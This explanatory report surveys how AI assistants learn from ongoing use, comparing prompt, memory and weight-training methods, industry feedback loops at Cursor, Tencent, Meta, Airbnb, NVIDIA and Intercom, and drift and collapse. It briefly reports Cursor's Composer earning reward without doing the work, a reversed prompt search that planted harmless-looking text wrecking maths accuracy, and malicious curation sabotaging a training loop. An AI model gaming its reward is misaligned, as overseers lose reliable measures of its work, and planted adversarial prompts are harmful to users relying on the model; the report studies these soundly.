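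Two of the methods did not change the model's weights. CASCADE retrieved successful past cases as examples, and EvoSkill turned feedback into written procedures, or *skills*, that the assistant could open. REINFORCE++ trained the weights on the single scored attempt.

Tan and colleagues' own method, *self-rewarded exploration* (SRE), provides the multiple attempts at the same task that GRPO needs. After the user has responded, the program restores a copy of the files as they were at the start and makes seven more attempts, which the user never sees. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's comment into a checklist and scores the attempts against it, and GRPO trains on the differences in their scores.

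The table shows the results for Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google. The "live" columns give the average change in score during the stream, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. The "new tasks" columns give scores on 200 separate tasks afterwards.

| Method | What changes | Research, live | Research, new tasks | Office, live | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
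| EvoSkill | Skills | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Memory | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | Weights | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

On research tasks, training the weights worked far better. On office tasks, retrieving old cases beat REINFORCE++ and came within about a point of SRE on new tasks, with much less effort, but SRE did better than retrieval while the assistant was in use.

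SRE barely improved the model over the first 100 research tasks, but the score on new tasks reached 28.1 after 200 and 34.6 after 500. The refund shop gets 500 requests in a day, but it couldn't copy SRE exactly because it can return a copy of its order records to an earlier state but can't do the same with a customer. Tan and colleagues also had to give missing or invalid files a score of zero to stop the reward from collapsing after about 40 training steps with REINFORCE++ on the office tasks.

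Written skills helped Qwen3.5-9B little, partly because it rarely read them. It opened the skills available to it less than 1% of the time, and scored about 57 with them and 56 without. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, opened its skills 80% of the time and scored 87.5, compared with 81.1 without them. Qwen still did worse when both models received the same skill, averaging 63.0 to GLM-5.2's 91.4 on the 83 tasks that both completed. A small model may need training because it can't make good use of written advice.

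A system can also retrieve the wrong advice from memory. In one case, the task was to check a paper's arithmetic, and CASCADE retrieved a past success with the same paper and code. But that earlier task had been to match the paper's method to its code. The assistant skipped most of the arithmetic and scored 0.33 out of 1.

### Training overnight

In *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), an assistant learns while its user is away. The paper's benchmark simulates one user with fixed preferences, who brings 20 kinds of task on each of four days. After each of the first three days, the program updates the assistant's weights in two stages.

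In the first stage, a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rewrites the assistant's attempts into correct ones. The program replays each rewrite in the simulated environment and fine-tunes the assistant on those that succeed. In the second stage, the assistant tries the tasks again, and the outside model replaces only the earliest bad step in each attempt. The assistant continues from there by itself. GRPO then compares the original attempts with the repaired ones.

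The scores combine how well the system completes the task, avoids wasted steps and respects the user's preferences. They cover both training tasks and new ones.

| Model | Better of two memory methods | OpenClaw-RL (weights) | Sleep-time training (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9 | 21.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1 | 31.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.0 | 13.7 | 21.0 |

Sleep-time training won easily, but the middle column shows that changing the weights wasn't enough by itself. OpenClaw-RL also trains the weights, and it did about as well as memory. Sleep-time training did better because it learned from corrected attempts that the program had replayed and checked. The memory methods didn't get these, although they used the same outside model to write their notes. Both stages were necessary, since the smallest model scored only about 24 with either one alone. Much of the gain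 therefore comes from a small model learning from a larger one's repairs, as Keeta's assistant did.

The method produced habits that lasted without reminders. When the request contained no hint of the user's preferences, the smallest model scored 39.3, compared with 23.5 for the better memory method. On kinds of task it had never trained on, it scored 26.4, about twice the score of any rival. The evidence covers one invented user over four days.

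### Cost, speed and undoing mistakes

GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total for all six tasks. Sleep-time training for 20 kinds of task took 12 to 21 GPU-hours a night, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. SRE took 192.5 GPU-hours for its 1,800 research tasks, or about $580 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. None of these sums is large for a business, but training also needs people who can run it.

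Lessons stored as text add to what the model must read on every request, unlike lessons trained into its weights. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if a system keeps adding notes to its prompt, the total amount it reads can grow with the square of the number of updates. Suppose the refund shop adds ten 50-token notes a day. After 100 days, each request includes 50,000 extra tokens, and the assistant has read about 1.3 billion tokens of notes. After 200 days, the total is about 5 billion. Retrieving only the relevant notes avoids most of this, but someone has to maintain the collection. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that stale and low-quality entries build up and start to dominate the retrieved results.

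A note takes effect on the next request, and the shop can delete it just as quickly. To undo a bad training run, the shop has to restore an earlier checkpoint, which also removes anything useful the model has learned since. Staff can catch a mistaken rule about gift cards by reading it in a note, but not by reading the weights of a LoRA adapter.

But reading a prompt doesn't always let you predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking instructions that made a model perform worse. A few irrelevant facts in the prompt, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The model was mostly printing the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer itself. A new prompt therefore needs to pass tests before release as much as a new checkpoint does.

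Prompts and memories are also much easier to move to a new model than fine-tuned weights. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Tablan and colleagues' memories transferred in both directions between Sonnet and Mistral Large, and Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own. A LoRA adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the shop has to train again when a better base model comes out. It should keep its scored drafts and corrections for that retraining.

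### Are the weights worth changing?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on memory in AI systems, argues that most businesses don't need to change the model's weights. An assistant can write short notes and longer documentation for its successor. Even at 10,000 tokens a day, the notes would take 50 days to fill half of a million-token prompt, and by then a new model might be available to compress them. A privately trained model, by contrast, has to be retrained for each new release. It also loses some of the savings from *batching*, in which a provider processes many customers' requests together on the same weights.

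The essay's claim that a day's work, or even a month's, is too little data to teach a model anything new reliably now looks too pessimistic, at least for narrow tasks. SRE made clear progress within 200 to 500 pieces of feedback, although it made seven extra attempts for each one. The argument about new releases is stronger, particularly for a business that wants to use the best models available, since it often can't train them anyway.

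The best reason to change the weights is that some skills are hard to put into words. A clerk can write down the gift-card rule but would struggle to describe how to tell an honest complaint from a dishonest one. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a method for moving a prompt's contents into the weights, acknowledges that some experience can't be expressed as usable text and may need another kind of learning. GRPO's lead on competition maths fits this explanation. Even when a lesson can be written down, training may make it work better. In Dong and colleagues' puzzle games, models won more often when the lessons were trained into their weights than when the same lessons were put in the prompt.

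Training can also let a business use a smaller model. After sleep-time training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored more than ten points higher than the 9-billion-parameter model with memory. For a business that handles millions of requests or has to keep customer data on its own computers, running the smaller model could easily save enough to pay for the training.

These experiments give good reason to train small models on a steady stream of related work, especially when the operator can obtain checked corrections. They don't show that training beats a good memory on the strongest models. DEAL's main comparisons used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, and the largest model in *Sleep-Time Training* had 30 billion. The results for GLM-5.2 and Sonnet suggest that written advice becomes more useful as models improve, which would narrow the advantage of training.

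The refund shop should probably start with the prompt and memory. It could write down its rules, run something like GEPA on a few hundred scored drafts, and add a searchable memory for unusual cases. If the assistant still makes mistakes that the instructions plainly cover, or if only those mistakes rule out a cheaper model, the shop has a reason to train. It could then use its notes as training material and remove them from the prompt once the model behaves correctly without them. It would also have to keep training on old examples. *Cortex* reports that later updates disturbed earlier ones even when the weights holding the earlier ones were frozen, and that training on old questions again did much more to preserve them.

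## What have loops in working products achieved?

Several companies have trained models on the work their products do and published the results. Almost all the figures come from the companies themselves. Where they compared two models on live users, the main measure usually improved by between 2% and 7%. Some companies report larger gains, but from weaker comparisons.

### Cursor's Tab and Composer

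Cursor has the fastest published loops. Jackson and colleagues report that the Tab model they trained on accepted and rejected suggestions makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The model became the default in the editor.

Cursor reported that its new model showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Together, these figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. The model had learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, as its reward encouraged it to do. Hiding 21 of the old suggestions would have had the same effect only if programmers would have rejected all 21, so the new model probably wrote some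 better suggestions too. Cursor published only these relative changes, not the accept rate itself or the size of the comparison.

Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, mostly in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer accurately but not the person using it. Cursor also trains Composer on live work, which avoids having to simulate the user. Each five-hour cycle of this training uses billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and updates all the weights.

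Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which compares users given one version of a product with users given another. Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also came 10.3% sooner, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

An A/B test is good evidence because both groups use the product over the same period, so a holiday or a change elsewhere in the editor affects them equally. But Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. Both measures are also close to what the loop rewards, and Composer has sometimes earned that reward without doing the work. The result would be more convincing if, for example, the new version had also left fewer bugs in the code.

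Detecting improvements this small takes a lot of traffic. Suppose the refund shop's clerk approves 80% of drafts unchanged, and a new checkpoint raises that by the same 2.28%, to 81.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need about 7,300 drafts from each version. Collecting them would take a month, and a shop that retrains every Sunday would have trained four more versions by then.

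### Learning from the code that people keep

A programmer who rejects a suggestion usually goes on to write the correct code, so the log contains that code as well as the rejection. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this code to train the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, it records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, it treats whatever is now in the gap as the correct completion. A larger model trims this completion so that a person can check it in seconds, and another check removes faulty code and passwords. Some examples have an empty answer to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten others worked best, and too many made the model less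 likely to suggest anything.

The team fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights on these examples and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary human-made data. The figures are percentages.

| Users | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff | Suggestions accepted | 25.7 | 35.7 |
| | Share of code written by the model | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| External users | Suggestions accepted | 25.0 | 37.6 |
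| | Share of code written by the model | 36.1 | 40.6 |

The rise of more than 12 points among external users is the largest gain any of these companies reports from live use. It also suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of one company's programmers.

Inside Tencent, the acceptance rate rose by 39%, but the share of code written by the model rose by only 9%. That share should have risen much more if the model had kept offering as many suggestions of the same length. The new model therefore seems to have made fewer or shorter suggestions, which are easier to accept. A similar but larger change happened with Tab.

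The improvement inside Tencent also took five months, and Dong and colleagues attribute it to repeated changes in how they extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed the examples. They kept the main training set at 50,000 examples throughout. The monthly gains therefore reflect engineers' better data preparation more than a model improving by itself as it works. A separate test on Python code is better evidence that such a loop could continue. Scores rose, with a few irregularities, as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

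Echo is also a borderline case of a model learning from its own outputs, because the code left in the gap may be the model's suggestion, an edited version of it, or something the programmer typed from scratch. The method treats this code as correct, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick workaround the programmer means to replace.

### Clicks on advertisements

Meta published the most thoroughly documented test. Its advertising software suggests alternative wordings for an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model behind this feature, AdLlama, was trained to write text that gets people to click on ads.

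The training data came from old advertisements that advertisers had run with several wordings but the same picture and audience. A reward model learned to predict which wording in each pair had the higher *click-through rate*, the share of views that led to a click. Another reward model, trained to predict the rate directly, was worse at telling similar wordings apart. AdLlama, which has 7 billion weights, then learned by PPO to write text that the first reward model scored highly. The objective included a KL penalty, and also a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

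Over ten weeks from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate chosen examples. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The gain is statistically significant, but the published standard error implies that it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also used more wordings, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, although they created no more advertisements. This suggests that they liked the suggestions. But the extra wordings could themselves have raised the click-through rate, even if the average wording were no better, because Meta's system favours whichever performs best. The gain is useful to the advertiser either way, but clicks are a proxy for sales. Meta didn't use sales as the reward because purchases are too rare to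 give a clear signal.

AdLlama was trained once, on old advertisements that people had written, so this was not yet a loop. Jiang and colleagues call it a single round of reinforcement learning on past data, and suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own text back into training as a next step. The experiment does show that training a language model on a noisy business outcome, averaged over many thousands of views, can improve its performance on live traffic.

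### Airbnb's support staff

The refund shop is more like Airbnb's support desk, where 40 workers labelled the model's output while they dealt with customers (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-in-the-Loop*). For each case, the worker marked which of two suggested replies was better and by how much, then recorded whether they had used it and why. They also rated the documents the system had retrieved and added any that were missing. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day and stayed about as productive as colleagues who labelled none.

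Airbnb used more than 5,000 labelled cases to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Retraining took weeks, down from three months when staff labelled old cases in spreadsheets. The table compares the original system with versions trained on each kind of label. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original | Labels on old cases | Labels on live cases |
|---|---|---|---|
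| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Match with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |

Airbnb's main result is an 8.4% improvement in helpfulness, from 0.658 to 0.713. Fine-tuning on the older kind of label produced 60% of that gain, and adding the live labels produced the other 40%. The live labels' share may be overstated, because the test cases came from the same live labelling. Staff also used the suggested replies 4.5% more often.

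The live labels seem to have been better. When reviewers checked labels against what the worker had done for the customer, agreement on which documents were relevant was 0.923 for live labels and 0.436 for labels on old cases. A worker who has just answered a customer knows which policy mattered. Most of the labelling could wait until the reply had gone out, except for noting missing documents, where agreement was 76.5% if workers did it at once and 63.9% if they did it later.

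Zhao and colleagues also found that training only on the replies that workers clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. The refund shop might likewise train on a draft only if the clerk both liked it and sent it.

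### NVIDIA's 495 complaints

Companies often call these loops *data flywheels*. The idea is that using a product produces data that improves it, which attracts more use. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about topics such as holidays, policies and IT. About 30,000 people could use the assistant, and about 800 did each week. Over three months, users gave it 729 thumbs-up ratings and 495 thumbs-down.

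The team checked the 495 complaints for two kinds of fault. In 26 of them (5.25%), the *router* had sent the question to the wrong part of the system, as when it treated a question about vacation days as one about public holidays. In an estimated 3.2%, the system had reworded the question wrongly, for example by misreading a department's initials.

A model judge helped to find the routing errors, but people confirmed only 32 of the 140 it flagged. That 23% precision is hard to reconcile with the 77% accuracy that Shukla and colleagues report for the judge. They had no automatic way to find the rewording errors, so they read 250 complaints by hand, found ten examples, and concluded that this method would not work at a larger scale.

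A model with 8 billion weights, trained on the 32 corrections and 729 other examples, matched the 96% accuracy of the router's previous 70-billion-weight model and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Without training, the small model was right 14% of the time, or 86% with a better prompt. Training therefore made a cheaper model usable but did not raise the router's accuracy.

For the rewording, they chose four of the ten examples and had a much larger model generate 5,000 similar ones. A small model trained on most of these scored 77.5% on the rest, compared with 73.8% for the old large model. The difference is fewer than 20 of about 500 test questions, all of them model-generated.

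The effect on employees was probably small. Fixing both faults completely would have removed about 8% of complaints, and the faster models cut about one second from replies that took around 12 seconds. Shukla and colleagues report no change in users' ratings afterwards. The more useful finding for other companies may be how little feedback users gave. If usage stayed near 2,000 queries a week, they rated about one answer in twenty.

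### Fin Apex

Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, works on a much larger scale. Its main answering model came from outside developers, most recently Anthropic, until Intercom replaced it in 2026 with its own model, Apex 1.0. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Apex took over almost all English-language chat and email conversations, and Fin was resolving nearly two million customer issues a week.

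VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Apex by reinforcement learning on whether conversations had ended in a resolution. Intercom started from an open model that it refuses to name. In Intercom's figures, Apex resolved 73.1% of issues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed 69.6%. Apex's answers contained 65% fewer *hallucinations*, or invented statements, than Sonnet 4.6's. Apex also cost about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models. Because Intercom charges a fixed $0.99 per resolution, that saving may matter more to it than two extra resolutions per hundred conversations.

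Intercom describes the comparisons as production tests over six months, so they probably reflect real customers. It has not published the number of conversations or the margin of error. The example Intercom chose is a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. That increase is more than three times as large as Apex's lead over GPT-5.4. The resolution rate includes "soft" resolutions, in which the customer simply leaves.

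Fin resolved 23% of issues when it launched and averaged 67% across customers by the time Intercom announced Apex. Outside developers supplied the main answering model for nearly all of that period, so most of the improvement must have come from their better models and from Intercom's work on the rest of the system, rather than from Apex.

Apex 2.0 followed later in 2026. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0, though this count probably leaves out soft resolutions. Hallucinations fell by 16.5%. But Apex 2.0 combined "a stronger base model with new post-training data", so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from learning on Fin's own conversations. To find out, Intercom would have to train the old base model on the new data.

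The training data are past Fin conversations with identifying details removed. They exclude conversations from customers who have opted out or whose accounts run in Fin's European or Australian regions. A company with varied customers may therefore improve its model mainly on conversations from those whose data it can use.

### Buying a loop from another company

Companies without a research team can buy a self-improvement loop. Trajectory, co-founded by Ronak Malde, sells software that records how people use an AI product, including their corrections and repeated requests, and trains the product's model on that data. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* (2026) lists Clay, which makes sales software, Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, and the legal AI company Harvey among the company's customers. MediaPost reports that Trajectory trains customers' models weekly and hopes to do so hourly,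 or after every interaction.

None of these customers has published a measured gain from live use. In Trajectory's *The Platform for Continual Learning*, Clay's chief executive says the company is "testing a model" and has seen it learn from its mistakes. A Decagon engineer describes a project to measure how well trained models follow each client's instructions. Harvey's president talks about what Harvey and Trajectory are "building toward".

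The only firm number comes from a benchmark. Trajectory trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA, for Harvey's set of legal tasks in under 24 hours. ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026) reports that the share of new tasks the model completed without a fault rose from 0% to 5.8%. That score is low, but it placed the model between leading commercial models that cost at least ten times as much to run. The result shows that Trajectory can train a large model quickly and usefully, but not whether lawyers' everyday corrections would improve the model.

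Harvey has also reported that a model based on Kimi K3 completes almost twice as many of the new tasks as Kimi K3 itself, a rise of 9 percentage points. On the contract tasks, the rise was 2 points. Harvey trained the model on artificial examples, public legal documents and work by human experts. Ordinary specialist training without a loop can also bring large gains, so a company considering a loop should compare the two.

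### How automatic are they?

These systems differ widely in how much people do between one version and the next.

| System | Time between updates | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours during training | Design the reward |
| Cursor Composer | As little as five hours | Design the tests, watch for odd behaviour and correct the reward |
| Trajectory | About a week | Choose the data and approve each update |
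| Airbnb | Weeks | Label every case used for training and check a sample of the labels |
| Echo | Monthly results over five months | Redesign the data preparation |
| NVIDIA | One update after three months | Diagnose the faults and manage the release |
| Fin Apex | Two numbered versions in 2026 | Choose the base model and the training data |
| Meta AdLlama | One update | Run the training once on old advertisements |

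Only Cursor's two systems come close to a closed loop, and people still intervene when the reward produces unwanted behaviour. Trajectory's service is human-in-the-loop because its customers must approve every update. Airbnb's system retrains automatically but depends on people for its labels. Echo, NVIDIA's assistant and Fin Apex are better described as periodic retraining directed by engineers.

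The amount of automation doesn't predict the size of the reported gain. Echo's engineers reported a ten-point rise in acceptance, while Composer's five-hour cycle produced changes of 2% to 3%. But Echo's model was small and had not previously learned from users' edits, whereas Cursor had already trained Composer 1.5 extensively in simulation. A model usually has more obvious faults to fix in its first update than in later ones.

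Frequent updates may still have advantages that these figures don't capture. They keep Cursor's training data on-policy, and the company's researchers believe older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. The researchers also hope to train versions for particular organizations, whose programmers may have their own conventions. Cursor has not published a comparison of five-hour and weekly updates, so it is unclear whether a smaller operator would lose much by updating less often.

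### Do the gains last?

The live tests give the best evidence about the first weeks after an update. The longest test with published dates is Meta's, which ran for ten weeks after a single round of training. A system that updates every five hours could go through more than 1,700 versions in a year, and Cursor's published results for Composer are a single set of differences without dates.

The gains measured for successive updates can overstate how much a product has improved. Twelve updates that each improved a product by 2% would make it 27% better. But if an operator releases every version that scores higher in a short test, some will have scored higher by chance, and the total improvement will be smaller than the test results suggest. Programmers who find that a model is usually right may also start accepting its suggestions with less care, which would raise the acceptance rate even if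 the code got no better.

An operator can measure the total effect of its updates by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old checkpoint for several months. The refund shop could send one request in twenty to the version it started with and have a supervisor judge a sample from both versions. The comparison would include any harm too gradual to show up in a weekly test.

Companies also choose which results to publish. A company whose loop made no difference has little reason to announce it, and several of these companies have a commercial interest in reporting gains. NVIDIA built its assistant's flywheel with software it markets to other businesses, and Intercom uses Apex's results to win customers from its rivals. The published gains are therefore probably higher than a typical company should expect from its first attempt.

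## How does a loop make a model narrower or worse over time?

*Drift* is an unwanted change in a model's behaviour that builds up over successive updates. Each update can pass its tests and still add to the drift, because the harm from one round is often too small to notice. A model can learn to repeat its own mistakes, produce less varied work, lose skills outside the task, or become less safe. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

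### Mistakes that become training data

In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set a program called the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) to read the web around the clock and teach itself to read better. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. People supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. In every round, NELL used the facts it had already accepted to learn new ways of finding facts, then added the best-supported new ones and retrained on the larger collection.

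By the end of its run, NELL held 242,453 beliefs, about 74% of which were correct. Judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Carlson and colleagues attribute part of this decline to NELL learning the easiest facts first, but NELL's mistakes also led it to make more mistakes.

For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as a baked good. The word often appeared before "are enabled in", as it does in instructions for web browsers, so NELL treated other phrases in that position as probable baked goods. One of these was "persistent cookies", which are files that a browser stores. A separate component, which assessed phrases by their form, accepted this one because it ended in "cookies", and NELL added persistent cookies to its list of baked goods.

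The designers had relied on the components making independent mistakes. If two components each independently approve 10% of wrong facts, both approve only 1%. Here both had learned from the same belief, so the second check added little. NELL also never withdrew a belief, whereas Yarowsky's word-sense program could remove a label when its confidence in that label fell. Later versions of NELL could delete beliefs and received corrections from people, and its reading accuracy rose over the following years.

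The damage varied widely between categories, so an average score can hide a category that has failed completely. NELL's beliefs about record labels were 100% correct in all three periods, while its beliefs about card games fell from 40% correct to 20% and then to 0% as casino spam filled the category.

Mistakes die out if each one causes fewer than one new mistake on average, and spread if it causes more. Suppose ten wrong drafts get into the refund shop's training data, and each leads to an average of 0.5 more the next week. The ten lead to five, then to two or three, and the total never exceeds 20. If each leads to 1.2 instead, the total passes 300 after ten more weeks. The clerk only has to catch enough mistakes to keep that average below one. A model that rewards its own most common answer can collapse because nobody checks whether that answer is wrong.

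### Losing variety by copying

A model repeatedly trained on samples of its own output tends to lose variety, even if the samples contain no errors. Suppose a program writes replies whose lengths follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 80 words and a standard deviation of 20. Each round, it writes 100 replies, measures the mean and variance of their lengths, and uses both to set the distribution for the next round.

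The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The program measures these distances from the mean of its own sample, which fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does, so it slightly underestimates the variance. On average,

next variance = (1 − 1/n) × current variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 words instead of 20. Most runs keep less than this, because a few runs with a wide spread pull the average up. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains. The average length also drifts, typically by about 16 words.

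*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this kind of training as a random walk and finds that biased estimates speed up the loss. Removing the bias doesn't stop the loss. If the program divided by n − 1 instead of n, the expected variance would stay constant, but half of all runs would still end with less than about 36% of the starting variance.

Larger samples greatly slow the loss of variance. At 3,500 drafts a week, a year of weekly rounds would remove only about 1.5% of it. Rare kinds of reply are easier to lose. One that appears on average once in 3,500 drafts has a 37% chance of being absent in any given week, and a model that exactly copied that week's frequencies would never write it again.

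### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

This decline is usually called *model collapse*. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that studies of collapse largely assumed that each round's output replaces the earlier data. In practice, developers often keep the old data and add to it.

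They compared the two approaches on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data came from outside the loop but not from people. In each round, they trained a small new model, with 9 million to 125 million weights, from scratch and had it write as much text as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth round one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error on held-out stories stayed level or fell. The larger training set accounted for only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

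Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models. If each round's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the output from round i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/i². The error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

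Models can still lose some variety when data accumulates. In a test on photographs of faces, the models kept producing both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a finding that accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a stronger negative result, that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable on synthetic data alone and stresses keeping a high enough share of real data.

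Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stops growing, even if it settles above the error of a model trained on real data. An operator would want to know how large that final error is.

The refund shop's model is at less risk than the models in these experiments because customers write new messages every day and the clerk's verdicts also come from outside the model. The model writes only the replies, and the shop could easily protect their variety by keeping a few thousand staff-written replies and including some in every training batch.

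### Losing variety by choosing

A self-improvement loop usually trains a model on a selection of its own outputs, which can narrow the model much faster than training on all of them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which the model generates several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model is trained on the picks.

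Suppose the refund assistant writes short and detailed replies equally often, and people prefer the short ones 2 to 1. If they choose from a very large number of candidates, each round doubles the odds of a short reply. After five rounds, the odds rise from even to 2^5, or 32 to 1. With only two candidates, the shift is slower because both are often the same style, so choosing between them doesn't favor either style. The table shows the percentage of short replies.

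| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 2 | 80 | 66 |
| 3 | 89 | 74 |
| 4 | 94 | 80 |
| 5 | 97 | 86 |

The shop wants this when there is one right answer, such as the amount of a refund, but less so when the answer is a matter of taste. If the 2-to-1 preference means that a third of customers like detailed replies, the loop will eventually stop producing the replies those customers want.

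Ferbach and colleagues prove that when each round chooses from many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t for diverging from the original model. The strength is 1/5 after five rounds and 1/50 after fifty, so the original model has less and less influence.

Adding reference data in every round limits the shift. If old replies, split evenly between the two styles, made up half of each training batch, the share of short replies in the many-candidate case would settle at about 64%. If old replies made up only a tenth, the share would settle at about 91%.

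Those calculations assume that people's tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes move towards whatever the model produces. If the model then trains only on the users' picks, an output with a large enough early lead can take over completely, even if it isn't better, because users come to prefer what they see most. If training also includes enough reference data, the system settles in the same place wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues reached these results mainly through mathematics and checked them on small image and text models, so an operator can't use them to predict how fast real customers' tastes would change.

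A loop also needs plenty of real data to protect it from sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model trained on honestly selected outputs produced more and more aeroplanes, the preferred kind of image. When the selection was malicious, a limited amount of real data failed to keep the model in line with that preference.

### Forgetting other abilities

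Training a model on one task can make it worse at others because the tasks share weights. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The refund assistant might become better at refunds but worse at product questions, and the refund tests wouldn't reveal the decline.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning on examples the model didn't generate. They used different settings to train dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science or tool use, then tested older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning damaged them substantially. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty, so no such penalty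 was protecting the older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Suppose the refund assistant gives one correct reply with a probability of 0.6, a different correct reply with a probability of 0.1, and wrong replies the rest of the time. Training on its own correct replies raises the first two probabilities to about 0.86 and 0.14. The KL divergence from the old model is then log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If staff instead write training examples that always use the second reply, its probability rises to 1 and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Both new versions are always right, but the second is more than six times as far from the old model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are always right, the one produced by keeping only the old model's correct outputs has the smallest KL divergence from the old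 model.

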